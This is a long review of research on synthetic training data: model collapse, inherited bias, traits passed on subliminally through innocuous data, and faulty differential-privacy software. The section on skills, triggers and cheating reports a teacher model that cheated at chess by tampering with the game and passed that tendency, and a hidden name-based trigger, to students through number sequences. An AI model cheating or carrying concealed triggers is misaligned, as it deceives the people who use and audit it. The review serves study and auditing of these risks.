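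A simple average shows how a small share of synthetic data can matter. Suppose a hospital averages blood pressure readings, and 0.1 percent of them come from a generator that runs 20 points too high. The average will be 0.02 points too high no matter how many readings the hospital collects. With 10,000 readings, this error would go unnoticed, because random sampling alone typically moves the average by 0.2 points. With a million readings, the sampling error is also about 0.02 points, and collecting more barely makes the average more accurate.

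The result from Dohmatob and colleagues is compatible with the findings on accumulation because the two address different questions. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a model keeps improving as its dataset grows, assuming that the synthetic part keeps missing the truth by a fixed amount. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit from one generation to the next. A model's error can stay bounded over generations even if the model gains almost nothing from its newest trillion tokens.

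### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, whether catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. Four define it as a change in the model's output, which may lose variety, blur distinct groups together, lose rare cases, or include things that don't exist. The last, used by Dohmatob and colleagues, concerns the value of extra data.

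These definitions can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one experiment with a face generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the same figure supported their view that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had levelled off.

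Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming results come from unrealistic assumptions, above all that new data replaces old data in each generation. In practice, old data remains available after a model is trained, and real and synthetic text both accumulate. Meta trained the first three versions of its Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. The researchers forecast that error won't rise catastrophically, but they expect some rare cases and distinct groups to disappear, at an unknown rate. A version accepted at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, still lists eight definitions of model collapse and has a new title, *Multiple Definitions & Unrealistic Assumptions of Model Collapse Distract from Real World Threats*.

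The argument is persuasive for developers who train on the web, but it applies less well to the hospital. A hospital may make a synthetic copy so that it can delete the real records or lock them away, and every later generator would then train on synthetic data that had replaced the originals. The outside company has no real files to accumulate.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that total collapse can take a very long time. In a simple model where each generation redraws its data from the last, the expected number of generations until only one outcome is left is proportional to the size of the dataset. They estimate that, for the web, people could train trillions of models before noticing. But these figures are for total collapse, and a condition that only one patient has can disappear in the first generation.

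Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir proved in 2025 that models fitted by maximum likelihood can avoid collapse under accumulation, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but only if the models meet certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even though the original data is still in the pool. Turgeman and Tirer add that, for a dataset of a given size, the guarantee covers only a limited number of generations.

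### Rare cases and misleading counts

A hospital might count the rare patients in each release to check whether they are being lost. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* that such counts can look fine while the group's most typical members become less common. They trained image generators on fresh real pictures of clothing mixed with the previous generator's output, sometimes with noise added. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share.

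This can happen because noise pushes images of common items over the boundary into the rare category while scattering the genuine examples away from its centre. The number of heart failure patients in the hospital's data could stay the same while a growing share of them were distorted versions of patients with other conditions.

The training sets had only 128 examples, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about larger ones. An auditor may not need to run the whole chain, however. Zhang and colleagues trained single generations separately and combined the results to predict the risk after six rounds. The average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 percentage points for nine of the ten kinds of generator tested on simple two-dimensional data, and 16.4 points for the tenth, whose output kept drifting from round to round.

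### How much fresh real data a chain needs

In practice, new real data keeps arriving along with the synthetic data, and developers can't reliably separate the two. Turgeman and Tirer studied this case for a bell curve that is refitted each time the developer adds a batch of data, some of it real, to the pool. They showed that the fitted curve converges to the truth if and only if the new real data's share of the enlarged pool, summed over all rounds, grows without limit.

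The curve converges to the truth with any fixed share of real data above zero, even 1 percent. It also converges if that share shrinks towards zero slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a share of 1/ln t in round t shrinks slowly enough, but with a share of 1/√t the curve settles on something slightly wrong.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with purely real data, up to a constant factor. Above half, convergence slows sharply. Halving the squared error normally takes twice as much data, but it takes 32 times as much when 90 percent of each batch is synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 percent.

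Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on small photographs. Image quality rose above its starting point whenever some of the new data was real, but improved more slowly with more synthetic data. At high synthetic shares it stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) describes one possible cause. Diffusion software removes noise step by step and normally stops just before the end, because the final steps are numerically unstable. The next model learns the slightly noisy images as if they were correct. Even if every model learns perfectly, a chain that mixes a fixed share of fresh data with the latest model's output therefore settles on a blurred version of the real data. If 20 percent of each generation's data is fresh, the result has been through this blurring five times on average.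 Fine detail fades first. In theory, stopping a little later in each generation keeps the blurring from compounding.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) looked for the ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability for models that choose among many possible outputs, as language models do. They found that earlier work had underestimated this ratio, because the older measure of error shrinks automatically as the number of possible outputs grows. Their condition is sufficient but may be far stricter than necessary. For 100,000 possible outputs, one of their examples would require more than three trillion human examples per synthetic one, yet developers already pretrain working language models on mixtures that are at least a tenth synthetic.

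### What filtering changes

When real and synthetic data can't be told apart, one remedy is to improve detection. Turgeman and Tirer calculated how much perfect detection would help. The gain stays modest, however large the pool grows, when less than half of the new data is synthetic, but it can be very large when 90 percent is. In their example, which started from 20 real records, a mixed pool of a million records was about as informative as 100 real ones. Discarding the synthetic records would have left about 100,000 real ones, which are 1,000 times as informative.

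No detector reliably identifies all synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* lists watermarks as a way to find and remove it, but paraphrasing can erase them, and Myakala and colleagues saw no benefit from removing suspicious text before training. Filtering can also remove useful data, such as rephrased web pages, which are often useful for training.

Another kind of filter removes only the bad examples from the synthetic data, and its effect depends on what it compares the data with. Suppose a quality check removes the 5 percent of synthetic blood pressure readings furthest from the average. The bell curve fitted to the rest has only 76 percent of the variance, however many readings the hospital generates, and after five generations of replacement about a quarter is left. Sampling error with 100 readings reduced the variance by only 1 percent per generation. Witness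 Data Factory's rule of discarding records on which its three AI models disagree could do similar harm if a later generator trained on the remaining records. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) links biased selection to collapse more generally.

A filter helps if it brings in information from outside the chain. If the hospital compared its synthetic patients with laboratory results from new real patients and corrected whatever didn't fit, the comparison would partly substitute for fresh data. Marchi and colleagues caution that checking synthetic data can delay degeneration but adds a lot of computation and depends heavily on the quality of the checker.

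### What a provenance record would have to contain

Someone who receives only the latest synthetic dataset can't tell from its rows which regime produced it. They could tell from a provenance record that included the following:

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of real and synthetic records behind each generator | Gives the real share, which determines how quickly errors shrink |
| Whether the original real records were still in the training set | Separates replacement from accumulation |
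| Whether the generator trained on the whole pool or a sample, and the sample's size | Identifies fixed-size sampling |
| Real records added since the last generation, and their dates | Shows whether new information is arriving |
| Temperature, filters and the number of records discarded | Reveals losses that even unlimited data wouldn't prevent |
| The same entries for every earlier generator | Shows how many generations separate the data from real patients |

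The last row is the hardest to fill in and may matter most. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* treats a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each model to those that train on its output. A model avoids collapse if everything it keeps learning from can be traced back to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. But a model that learns partly from real data still collapses if it also keeps learning from a model that trains only on its own output. The company could therefore mix in its own real patient data and still have its model collapse because of its supplier's model, and a record that covers only the company's mixture wouldn't show this.

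Existing documents include some of this information. The lineage field in the Data & Trust Alliance's label could hold it, but the standards don't call for the number of generations or the share of real data. The EU's training summary lists the models that generated synthetic data, but not what those models were trained on.

The maker of a generator pretrained on the web can't complete the record, because a sizeable share of web pages now contains unlabelled AI text. A hospital that fits a generator to its own files already knows everything the record requires, except which diagnoses in those files came from a model. It can record those only if its doctors mark them when they enter them.

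## Biases and hidden traits passed on through synthetic data

The hospital could keep every real file, document every generation, and still supply data that makes the company's diagnostic model worse for women. The bias may already be in the real files, or the generator may add it. A language model can also pass on preferences through text that shows no sign of them, so reading the data wouldn't reveal them.

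### How a skew gets into the data

Suppose 500 of the hospital's 5,000 men and 500 of its 5,000 women have heart disease, and its doctors find 80 percent of the cases in men but only half of those in women. The files then list 400 men and 250 women with the disease. A perfect generator reproduces these recorded rates, and a model trained on its output learns a lower rate of heart disease for women than for men.

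A generator can also lose the distinctive patterns of small groups. It has few examples of them, so it tends to fill the gaps with patterns from everyone else, and over several generations rare cases disappear altogether. Something similar happens when a model labels synthetic patients by always choosing the most likely answer. If doctors diagnosed heart disease in 40 percent of women with certain symptoms, a model that draws labels at random in that proportion gives 40 percent of similar synthetic women the diagnosis, while one that always picks the most likely label gives it to none of them. *Data Feedback Loops* reports that how much bias is amplified depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data.

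A language model also brings biases from its pretraining. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 for biographies of people in six professions without mentioning gender. It wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six, including software engineering. A hospital that uses such a model to write synthetic discharge letters could end up with a mix of patients that resembles neither its own records nor the general population.

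### Experiments on inherited bias

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 3,600 biographies, replacing between 5 and 50 percent of the real ones with text that Llama had written. Some of the prompts used to generate this text deliberately introduced a bias, for example by contrasting men with women. They then tested how well the fine-tuned model named each person's profession. Whatever the type and amount of bias, it became more accurate about men and less accurate about women. It also recommended higher salaries for both, but the increase was usually larger for men.

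The prompts without any gender cue led to the widest disparities in hiring recommendations, although they had produced plenty of biographies of women. A buyer would therefore have learned little about these disparities by counting the men and women in the data. Over several rounds in which half the data was synthetic, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and accuracy eventually fell for everyone.

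The same experiment with GPT-4o-mini and 89,600 biographies had the opposite result, with lower salaries for men and higher ones for women. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training of the model to be fair made it favour women, and that training on its own output strengthened the tendency. If so, a buyer needs to know which model wrote the data to guess whom it will disadvantage. The team also tried warning the student that text might be biased, masking sensitive words, and adding a penalty that pulled the synthetic text closer to the real text. None worked across all the tasks.

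Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tracked bias over many generations of image models. They used digits coloured to create two artificial groups, photographs of celebrities, and a set of faces balanced by race and gender. In one set-up, a single generator supplied all the images, and each new classifier learned from the labels its predecessor gave them. Accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percent over 40 generations, and the gaps between groups widened.

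In the other set-up, each generator also trained on the previous one's images. The minority group's share of the generated celebrity faces fell to zero within ten generations. The balanced collection kept its balance of groups while its images deteriorated, so the share of each group isn't a reliable measure of damage either. Replacing half the synthetic data with real data greatly slowed the decline. The experiments are a worst case, since all the synthetic data came from the model immediately before.

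Wyllie and colleagues also show how an audit could miss all this. When they tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels instead of the original ones, accuracy was close to 100 percent and error rates were almost the same across groups. A hospital that evaluated the company's model on synthetic patients could get equally reassuring results. It needs to test the model on real patients whose diagnoses someone has checked.

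Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, suggest that bias can grow before other damage becomes obvious. They trained a Qwen model with 500 million parameters on 27,752 real biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then trained it for five more rounds, each time on biographies it had written by continuing the openings of real ones. They measured how differently the model recognised men and women in the same profession, averaging the squared differences across professions.

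This gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. It had already reached 15.8 after the first round, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had barely moved from 42 percent. By the fifth round, the MMLU score had fallen to 32 percent. The model's perplexity improved throughout, but the team measured it on each round's own training text, which may simply have become easier to predict.

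When the model wrote new biographies from a few examples instead, the gap peaked at 18.8 and then fell to 13.5. By then, its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent, and its MMLU score was near chance. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has come to perform poorly for both men and women. The results come from one small model and one dataset, and the gap fluctuated between rounds, so they are better evidence that bias can grow this way than of how fast it grows.

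### What privacy noise does to small groups

Differential privacy distorts small groups more than large ones, and whether it increases or decreases their share of the data depends on the method. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (2021) compared three private generators. PrivBayes, which builds tables from noisy counts, narrowed the difference in size between the majority and minority groups. PATE-GAN, a generative adversarial network, widened it. DP-WGAN narrowed it in some cases and widened it in others.

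Noise can enlarge a small group. At ε = 1, the hospital's noise had a standard deviation of 26 patients. If 12 patients have a rare condition, the noisy count is often below zero, and the software replaces negative counts with zero. This shrinks many of the downward errors but leaves the upward ones unchanged, so the published count averages about 17. A combination of age and diagnosis that no patient has would receive about 10 imaginary patients on average. A count of 2,000 still averages 2,000.

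PATE-GAN instead divides the source records among many small models, which vote on whether a candidate record looks real, and adds noise to the votes. If the hospital split its records among 50 models, at least 38 would have none of the 12 patients in their training data. Those models would probably vote against any synthetic patient with the condition.

Noise can make a group larger without describing it better. If it adds five patients to the 12, no real data determines their ages or treatments. In the same comparison, classifiers trained on the private data had larger or more variable losses of accuracy on minority groups. The losses grew with stronger privacy and more uneven data. A certificate that gives only overall accuracy would not show these losses.

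Some of this loss may be avoidable. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes computing private statistics separately for each group and then combining them. Each patient belongs to only one group, so this needn't use more of the privacy budget. The paper reports results for three leading generators of private tables. But the noise on a group of 12 would still be large however the calculation is arranged.

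### When balanced data helps

Makers can also use synthetic data to correct a skew. If the hospital has records for 9,000 older patients and 1,000 young ones, it can generate records for 8,000 more young patients. A tenth of the data has little influence on a diagnostic model trained to minimise its average error, so balancing the groups makes the model do better on young patients.

*Beyond Privacy* (2023) reviews methods that constrain a generator to produce fair data from unfair data, and argues that a publisher can then guarantee that any model trained on the result meets the chosen definition of fairness. Tiwald and Ebert applied this approach at the vendor MOSTLY AI in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021). They changed a generator's training so that its version of the Adult census data kept the relationships between columns but not the gender and racial biases, then checked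 the result by comparing the predictions of models trained on each version.

The value of such a guarantee depends on how fairness is defined. In the heart disease example, equal rates of diagnosis would require 150 more synthetic women with the disease. But the files don't show which of the 4,750 undiagnosed women are the 250 whom doctors missed. If the generator assigns the extra diagnoses at random, the data will meet this definition of fairness but misrepresent which women are ill. The company's model will then learn equal rates of diagnosis but still fail to recognise the disease in women.

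Wyllie and colleagues tested balancing in their chains of models. For each training batch they drew extra images, typically 25 percent more than they needed, and tried to include equal numbers of every combination of group and label. On the coloured digits, balancing the classifiers' batches raised accuracy and made the rates of favourable predictions more equal. On the celebrity faces it also reduced unfairness. It failed on the collection of faces balanced by race, because the first generator couldn't produce adequate images of most racial groups, and selecting among those images couldn't correct that. Balancing also exposes the small groups' records to more rounds of copying and mislabelling.

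Li, Chen and colleagues found some evidence that synthetic data can improve accuracy for less-represented cultures. Student models whose training data was 10 or 20 percent synthetic generally scored higher on tasks only indirectly linked to bias, such as detecting hate speech, for all four cultures tested, including Arabic. On tasks directly linked to bias, such as detecting misogyny, scores fell, and fell further as the synthetic share grew.

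So there is still little direct evidence that balanced generation improves accuracy for small groups, but it seems most likely to help when the group is large enough for the generator to learn and its labels are correct. The 8,000 extra young patients add little information about the young beyond what the original 1,000 provide. Giving the real 1,000 more weight in training might work just as well, so a fair trial would include that alternative. A balanced dataset can also serve mainly to give an appearance of diversity, which Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call diversity-washing.

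### Traits that leave no visible trace

A buyer can look for a skew by comparing groups, but there is nothing obvious to compare for a trait like the owl preference that Cloud and colleagues passed on through lists of numbers. Their experiments also used code and step-by-step reasoning, and covered misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences. Some teacher models were given their trait through an instruction and others through fine-tuning.

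Training on numbers might change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to owls. To control for this, the researchers fine-tuned a second student the same way on output from the base model without the trait, and counted only the difference between the two students as transfer.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with open models and confirmed it. Each teacher wrote 30,000 sequences, and the team filtered them and trained the student on 10,000. They then tried politicians. A Qwen control student named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06 percent of answers, while a student whose teacher favoured him did so in about 78 percent. Sequences of chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally less strongly than numbers.

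The effect varied by animal and by model. Students of Qwen teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's favorite animal less often than their controls did. Gemma showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. The trait could also disrupt the student more generally. Qwen students gave a proper one-word answer to the animal question only about half the time, compared with 99 percent for the controls. A buyer might notice this even without knowing about the trait.

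### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how unrelated data can carry a trait. Call the weights that teacher and student share at the start θ₀, and suppose fine-tuning has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On some unrelated input, let J describe how the model's output changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

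ηJᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply the step by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so whatever the input, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all. If the teacher reached Δ through a training step that taught it to like owls, a small move in that direction makes the student like owls slightly more. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses a similar single-step argument to show that a student can get better at the teacher's original task without seeing any answers to that task.

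The argument holds only if both models start from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different, and the change that brings its numbers closer to the teacher's could raise, lower or not affect its preference for owls. The theorem is also local. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of a whole training run, especially once the teacher has moved far from the starting point.

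The theorem doesn't directly cover a teacher that received its preference as an instruction, because its weights never changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. An instruction to love cats shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly consistent direction, called a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers installs a similar shift in the student. When the team removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

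They could also predict which preferences would transfer. For four animals, adding the vector directly to the base model produced no preference, and no preference for any of the four passed to a student. The explanation also fits the weaker transfer between unrelated models, because different models represent the same idea by different directions. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports the view that accidental features of the weights carry the signal. In its experiments, adding the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer much stronger.

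### Is it an artifact of one training method?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* gives several reasons to doubt that the effect matters in practice. Transfer disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all of the student's weights, and they found none in Llama 3.1. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. One student was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. It named wolves in 50 percent of answers with that prompt and 13 percent with no system prompt, close to the untrained model's 9 percent.

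Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, show that the link between subliminal learning and LoRA comes from the training settings. LoRA limits how freely training can change the model, and a lower rank makes the limit tighter. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the lowest possible LoRA rank named the cat in 87 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

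Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. After 40 passes over 10,000 sequences, the higher-rank students still showed less of the preference than students that made two passes over 25,800 different ones. The researchers suspect that many varied examples push the student towards a simple rule that fits them all and includes liking cats. They tuned the learning rate to produce the strongest transfer, so their percentages are closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer would see.

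The buyer's training choices matter for any certificate that a seller issues. Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit of synthetic data should consider how the buyer will use it, because the same file can be nearly harmless under one training setup and pass on a strong preference under another. Demonstrations of this effect usually need tens of thousands of generated examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), so a hospital that releases 500 synthetic letters is probably taking much less risk than a supplier that releases half a million.

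### Transfer between different models

If transfer required identical models, a buyer could avoid it by choosing a different model from the supplier's. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it does, using Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose developers published variants that differ in only one respect. They raised a teacher's preference for an animal, trained students on numbers the teacher generated, and compared them with control students. The table gives the share of runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than every control was, and the typical rise in that probability in those runs.

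| Teacher and student (Pythia, except the last row) | Runs that beat every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

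Transfer between different models therefore does occur, but it is usually tiny. The medians leave out the many runs that failed to beat the controls. There were exceptions, and the largest rise with both differences was 61 points. Among the OLMo models, sharing the pretraining corpus mattered slightly more than sharing the starting weights, so models can be close for reasons other than a shared name.

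Ordinary prose can carry a preference further, from one model family to another. This has happened in phantom transfer, which Feng and colleagues also studied, even after filtering. A teacher model told, for example, to love the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions, and a judging model given the target preference removes any suspicious answers. Later investigators found that language models and people could often identify the preference by reading the remaining text, so in that case the filter had missed clues.

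### Skills, triggers and cheating

Hidden traits matter more if they can be more complex than a harmless liking for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in phrases, then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent, while a control student's stayed at 27 percent.

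They also taught a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained the student only on number sequences, yet it answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and for none with male names. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

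In the chess experiment, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, which carry much more information than the words it wrote. A released file normally contains only the words. When the team tried to pass on an entirely new skill, predicting the output of a randomly constructed neural network, the student partly succeeded when trained on the probabilities and failed when trained on the text. Passing on a trigger through plain text was possible but took 4.5 million sequences.

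Tang and colleagues found that preferences also pass from a teacher model to a student model when the teacher grades the student's own writing. A few hundred distinct passages gave about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 did. This kind of training produces no synthetic dataset to certify.

### Reading the data and knowing its author

A list of numbers would pass a scan for names, an expert review or a fairness test. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from a control's. It reached an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The signal may be spread too thinly to detect in any one sequence. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These random sequences still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original trait transfer in the Pythia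 models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

Buyers can use a record of the teacher and its base model to spot a risk they can't detect in the text. If the company plans to fine-tune the model that wrote the hospital's clinical notes, it can switch to an unrelated model or investigate further. Checking names alone will raise many false alarms because most teachers have no worrying trait, and a match doesn't show what might transfer or how strongly. The teacher's instructions and fine-tuning data also matter, but dataset records rarely include them. Tang and colleagues found that moving statements of preference from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start left the teacher about as biased but sharply reduced how much of the bias its student learned.

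The record also needs to name any model that selected the data. In an experiment on a method called logit-linear selection, researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it score pairs of existing answers. The score measured how much the instruction increased the model's preference for the better-rated answer. Student models trained on the highest-scoring pairs could acquire the preference for owls. A supplier could truthfully certify data selected this way as written entirely by people.

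Chang (2026), in *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, makes the same distinction for synthetic speech. Tracing a model's behaviour to its data requires knowing what produced each item, but showing that the data caused the behaviour requires training runs or other experiments. A buyer can run a small experiment by fine-tuning two student models with the settings it plans to use, one on the purchased data and one on data from the unmodified base model, and comparing them. Privacy auditors already use a similar method. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on synthetic text so that faint traces of the source records accumulate in its weights, where an attack can measure them.

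The comparison works only for traits that the buyer thinks to test. Feng and colleagues recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, because many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but put the teacher's animal into a short story. A trait that depends on a trigger is harder to find. The student in the French experiment never answered in French when a prompt had a male name or no name, so a buyer who tried only those prompts would have found nothing wrong.

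## Privacy claims in practice, and whether certificates hide the gaps

Most hospitals would buy a generator rather than write one, so their patients' protection depends on what vendors offer and whether the software implements the mathematics correctly. Researchers have examined both, along with the privacy claims in research papers, and found that privacy claims are common but evidence for them is much rarer.

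### What vendors offer

Eleven of the twelve vendors in Ganev and De Cristofaro's study of similarity tests claimed to comply with privacy laws such as the GDPR, although there is no agreed standard for when synthetic data complies. Five of the twelve offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity tests, or on filters that delete synthetic records too close to real ones. The other seven offered differential privacy but also used such tests or filters, which can undo the formal guarantee if customers see the exact scores. Larger and better-funded companies were more likely to offer differential privacy, which takes specialist knowledge to build into a product.

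Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) say that half of the leading vendors rely only on similarity tests. Their table shows five of twelve, though the count would have been six before MOSTLY AI added differential privacy in November 2024. Ganev has a commercial interest in the comparison because he works for SAS, which owns Hazy, one of the vendors that offer differential privacy.

Both start-ups and large organisations use these tests. Amazon Web Services includes similarity measures in its privacy guarantee, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025). The European Commission used them to assess synthetic data made from cancer patients' records.

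Zhao and colleagues reviewed vendors' websites and documentation for seven commercial tools. The table combines their findings with the tests that Ganev and De Cristofaro recorded for the same companies.

| Tool | Differential privacy | Who checks the privacy claim | Similarity tests or filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonic.ai | Available, off by default | Nobody outside the company | Distance to closest record |
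| Hazy | Mentioned | The vendor, with its own risk scores | Distance to closest record |
| YData | Adjustable ε | The vendor, with its own tests | Identical matches, distance |
| Gretel | Optional | The vendor, with its own scores | Filters for near-copies and outliers |
| Syntho | None | SAS experts reviewed the data's quality | All three common tests |
| MOSTLY AI | Optional | Security auditors (SOC 2 and ISO 27001) | All three common tests |
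| DataCebo | Adjustable ε | The customer, with a bundled measuring tool | Identical matches |

Tonic.ai's product supports differential privacy but doesn't apply it by default, so a hospital that kept the default settings would not give its patients that protection. None of the seven vendors documented an independent audit of how much private information its synthetic data leaks.

Even specialists find it hard to establish what a vendor offers. Ganev and De Cristofaro list DataCebo as having no differential privacy, while Zhao and colleagues found a version with an adjustable ε. Zhao and colleagues also list MOSTLY AI as having optional differential privacy in their summary but none in their appendix. Product updates may explain some of these discrepancies. Neither team attacked the commercial products, so the surveys show what vendors promise and check but provide little evidence of how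 much any vendor's data leaks.

### Faults in the software

A vendor that does offer differential privacy may have implemented it wrongly. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, tested two implementations of each of three methods for generating private tables (PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN). For each experiment they trained 10,000 generators, some with a chosen record and some without it, and compared the resulting lower limit on ε with the implementation's claimed value.

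Five of the six programs leaked more than they claimed. Four read the list of categories or the range of each column straight from the private data, the same fault that exposed outliers in the Texas hospital records. The others were subtler:

- **A reused random seed.** Software computes its random noise from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same noise every time. Synthcity, a popular library of generators, fixed the seed so that users could reproduce their results, and its sample code didn't mention this. With the noise fixed, an attacker can run the program with and without Maria's record and see which output matches the release.
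- **A wrong privacy analysis.** One DPWGAN program was an entry in a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. It stopped training when its privacy budget ran out, but for small values of ε it worked out that moment from the exact number of records. Adding Maria's record changed how long the program trained.
- **Too little noise.** An older version of DataSynthesizer, which implements PrivBayes, added about half the noise it needed.

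The table gives the ε that each program claimed and the lower limit that an audit established.

| Program | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|
| DPWGAN, NIST competition entry | 0.1 | 35.8 |
| DPWGAN, NIST competition entry | 0.4 | 34.9 |
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer 0.1.4 | 1 | 2.03 |
| PrivBayes, DataSynthesizer 0.1.4 | 2 | 3.92 |
| PrivBayes, later DataSynthesizer | 4 | 4.62 |

An ε of 35.8 guarantees practically no privacy. The fault appeared only in the unusual setting where the program trained on one record at a time, but experts had reviewed and approved the code for the competition.

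Rounding errors can also cause leaks. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a program can produce only some of the values that the mathematics assumes. Which values are possible can depend on whether Maria's record was included. In 2023, Johan Lokna and colleagues found faults of this kind in MST and in AIM, another leading generator of private tables. Annamalai and colleagues found violations in every program they tested except MST's competition version.

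Most of these faults showed up in attacks that used only the synthetic data, but the auditors could run each program thousands of times on data they had chosen. A buyer with a single released file can't do that. Attacks on synthetic data alone can also miss subtler faults. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked one version of MST this way, they measured an ε of zero, against a claimed 4. With access to the generator, they measured 3.10, and they used the same kind of access to measure how far DataSynthesizer's noise fell short. The testing is practical for anyone who can run the software. Training 10,000 generators took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on a 32-core server, depending on the program.

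PATE-GAN, the generator in which small models vote on whether records look real, did worse. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) examined six public implementations, three of them released by members of the team that invented the method, and reported 19 privacy violations. At a claimed ε of 1, all six leaked more than that value allows, even to an attacker with only the synthetic data. Two implementations had no voting models, and in one of those the programmer used the wrong Python symbol for "to the power of" in calculating the noise. Synthcity's version miscounted its privacy budget and severely underestimated ε.

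The faults also affected the method's reputation for accuracy. None of the six implementations matched the results in the original paper, with average shortfalls of 25 to 77 percent. But the first public version let users supply the exact share of each label in the private data, a leak that the privacy calculation left out. When the researchers used this option, the shortfall shrank from about 25 percent to 3 percent. The leak may therefore explain part of the method's apparently good balance of privacy and accuracy.

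*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds such mistakes faster. It runs a program on data that includes Maria and saves the result of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program without her data, replacing the results of the noisy steps with the saved ones. Only the noisy steps may use private data directly, so everything computed from their results should be identical in both runs, and any difference is a leak. The tool also checks how much Maria's record changed the input to each noisy step. If the program assumes she changes a count by at most one, but she changes it by five because she was admitted five times, the noise is too small.

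The team audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries, some of which generate synthetic data, and found 13 violations. They also point out that a cryptographic proof can correctly show that the maker ran the agreed program even if the program's privacy analysis is wrong.

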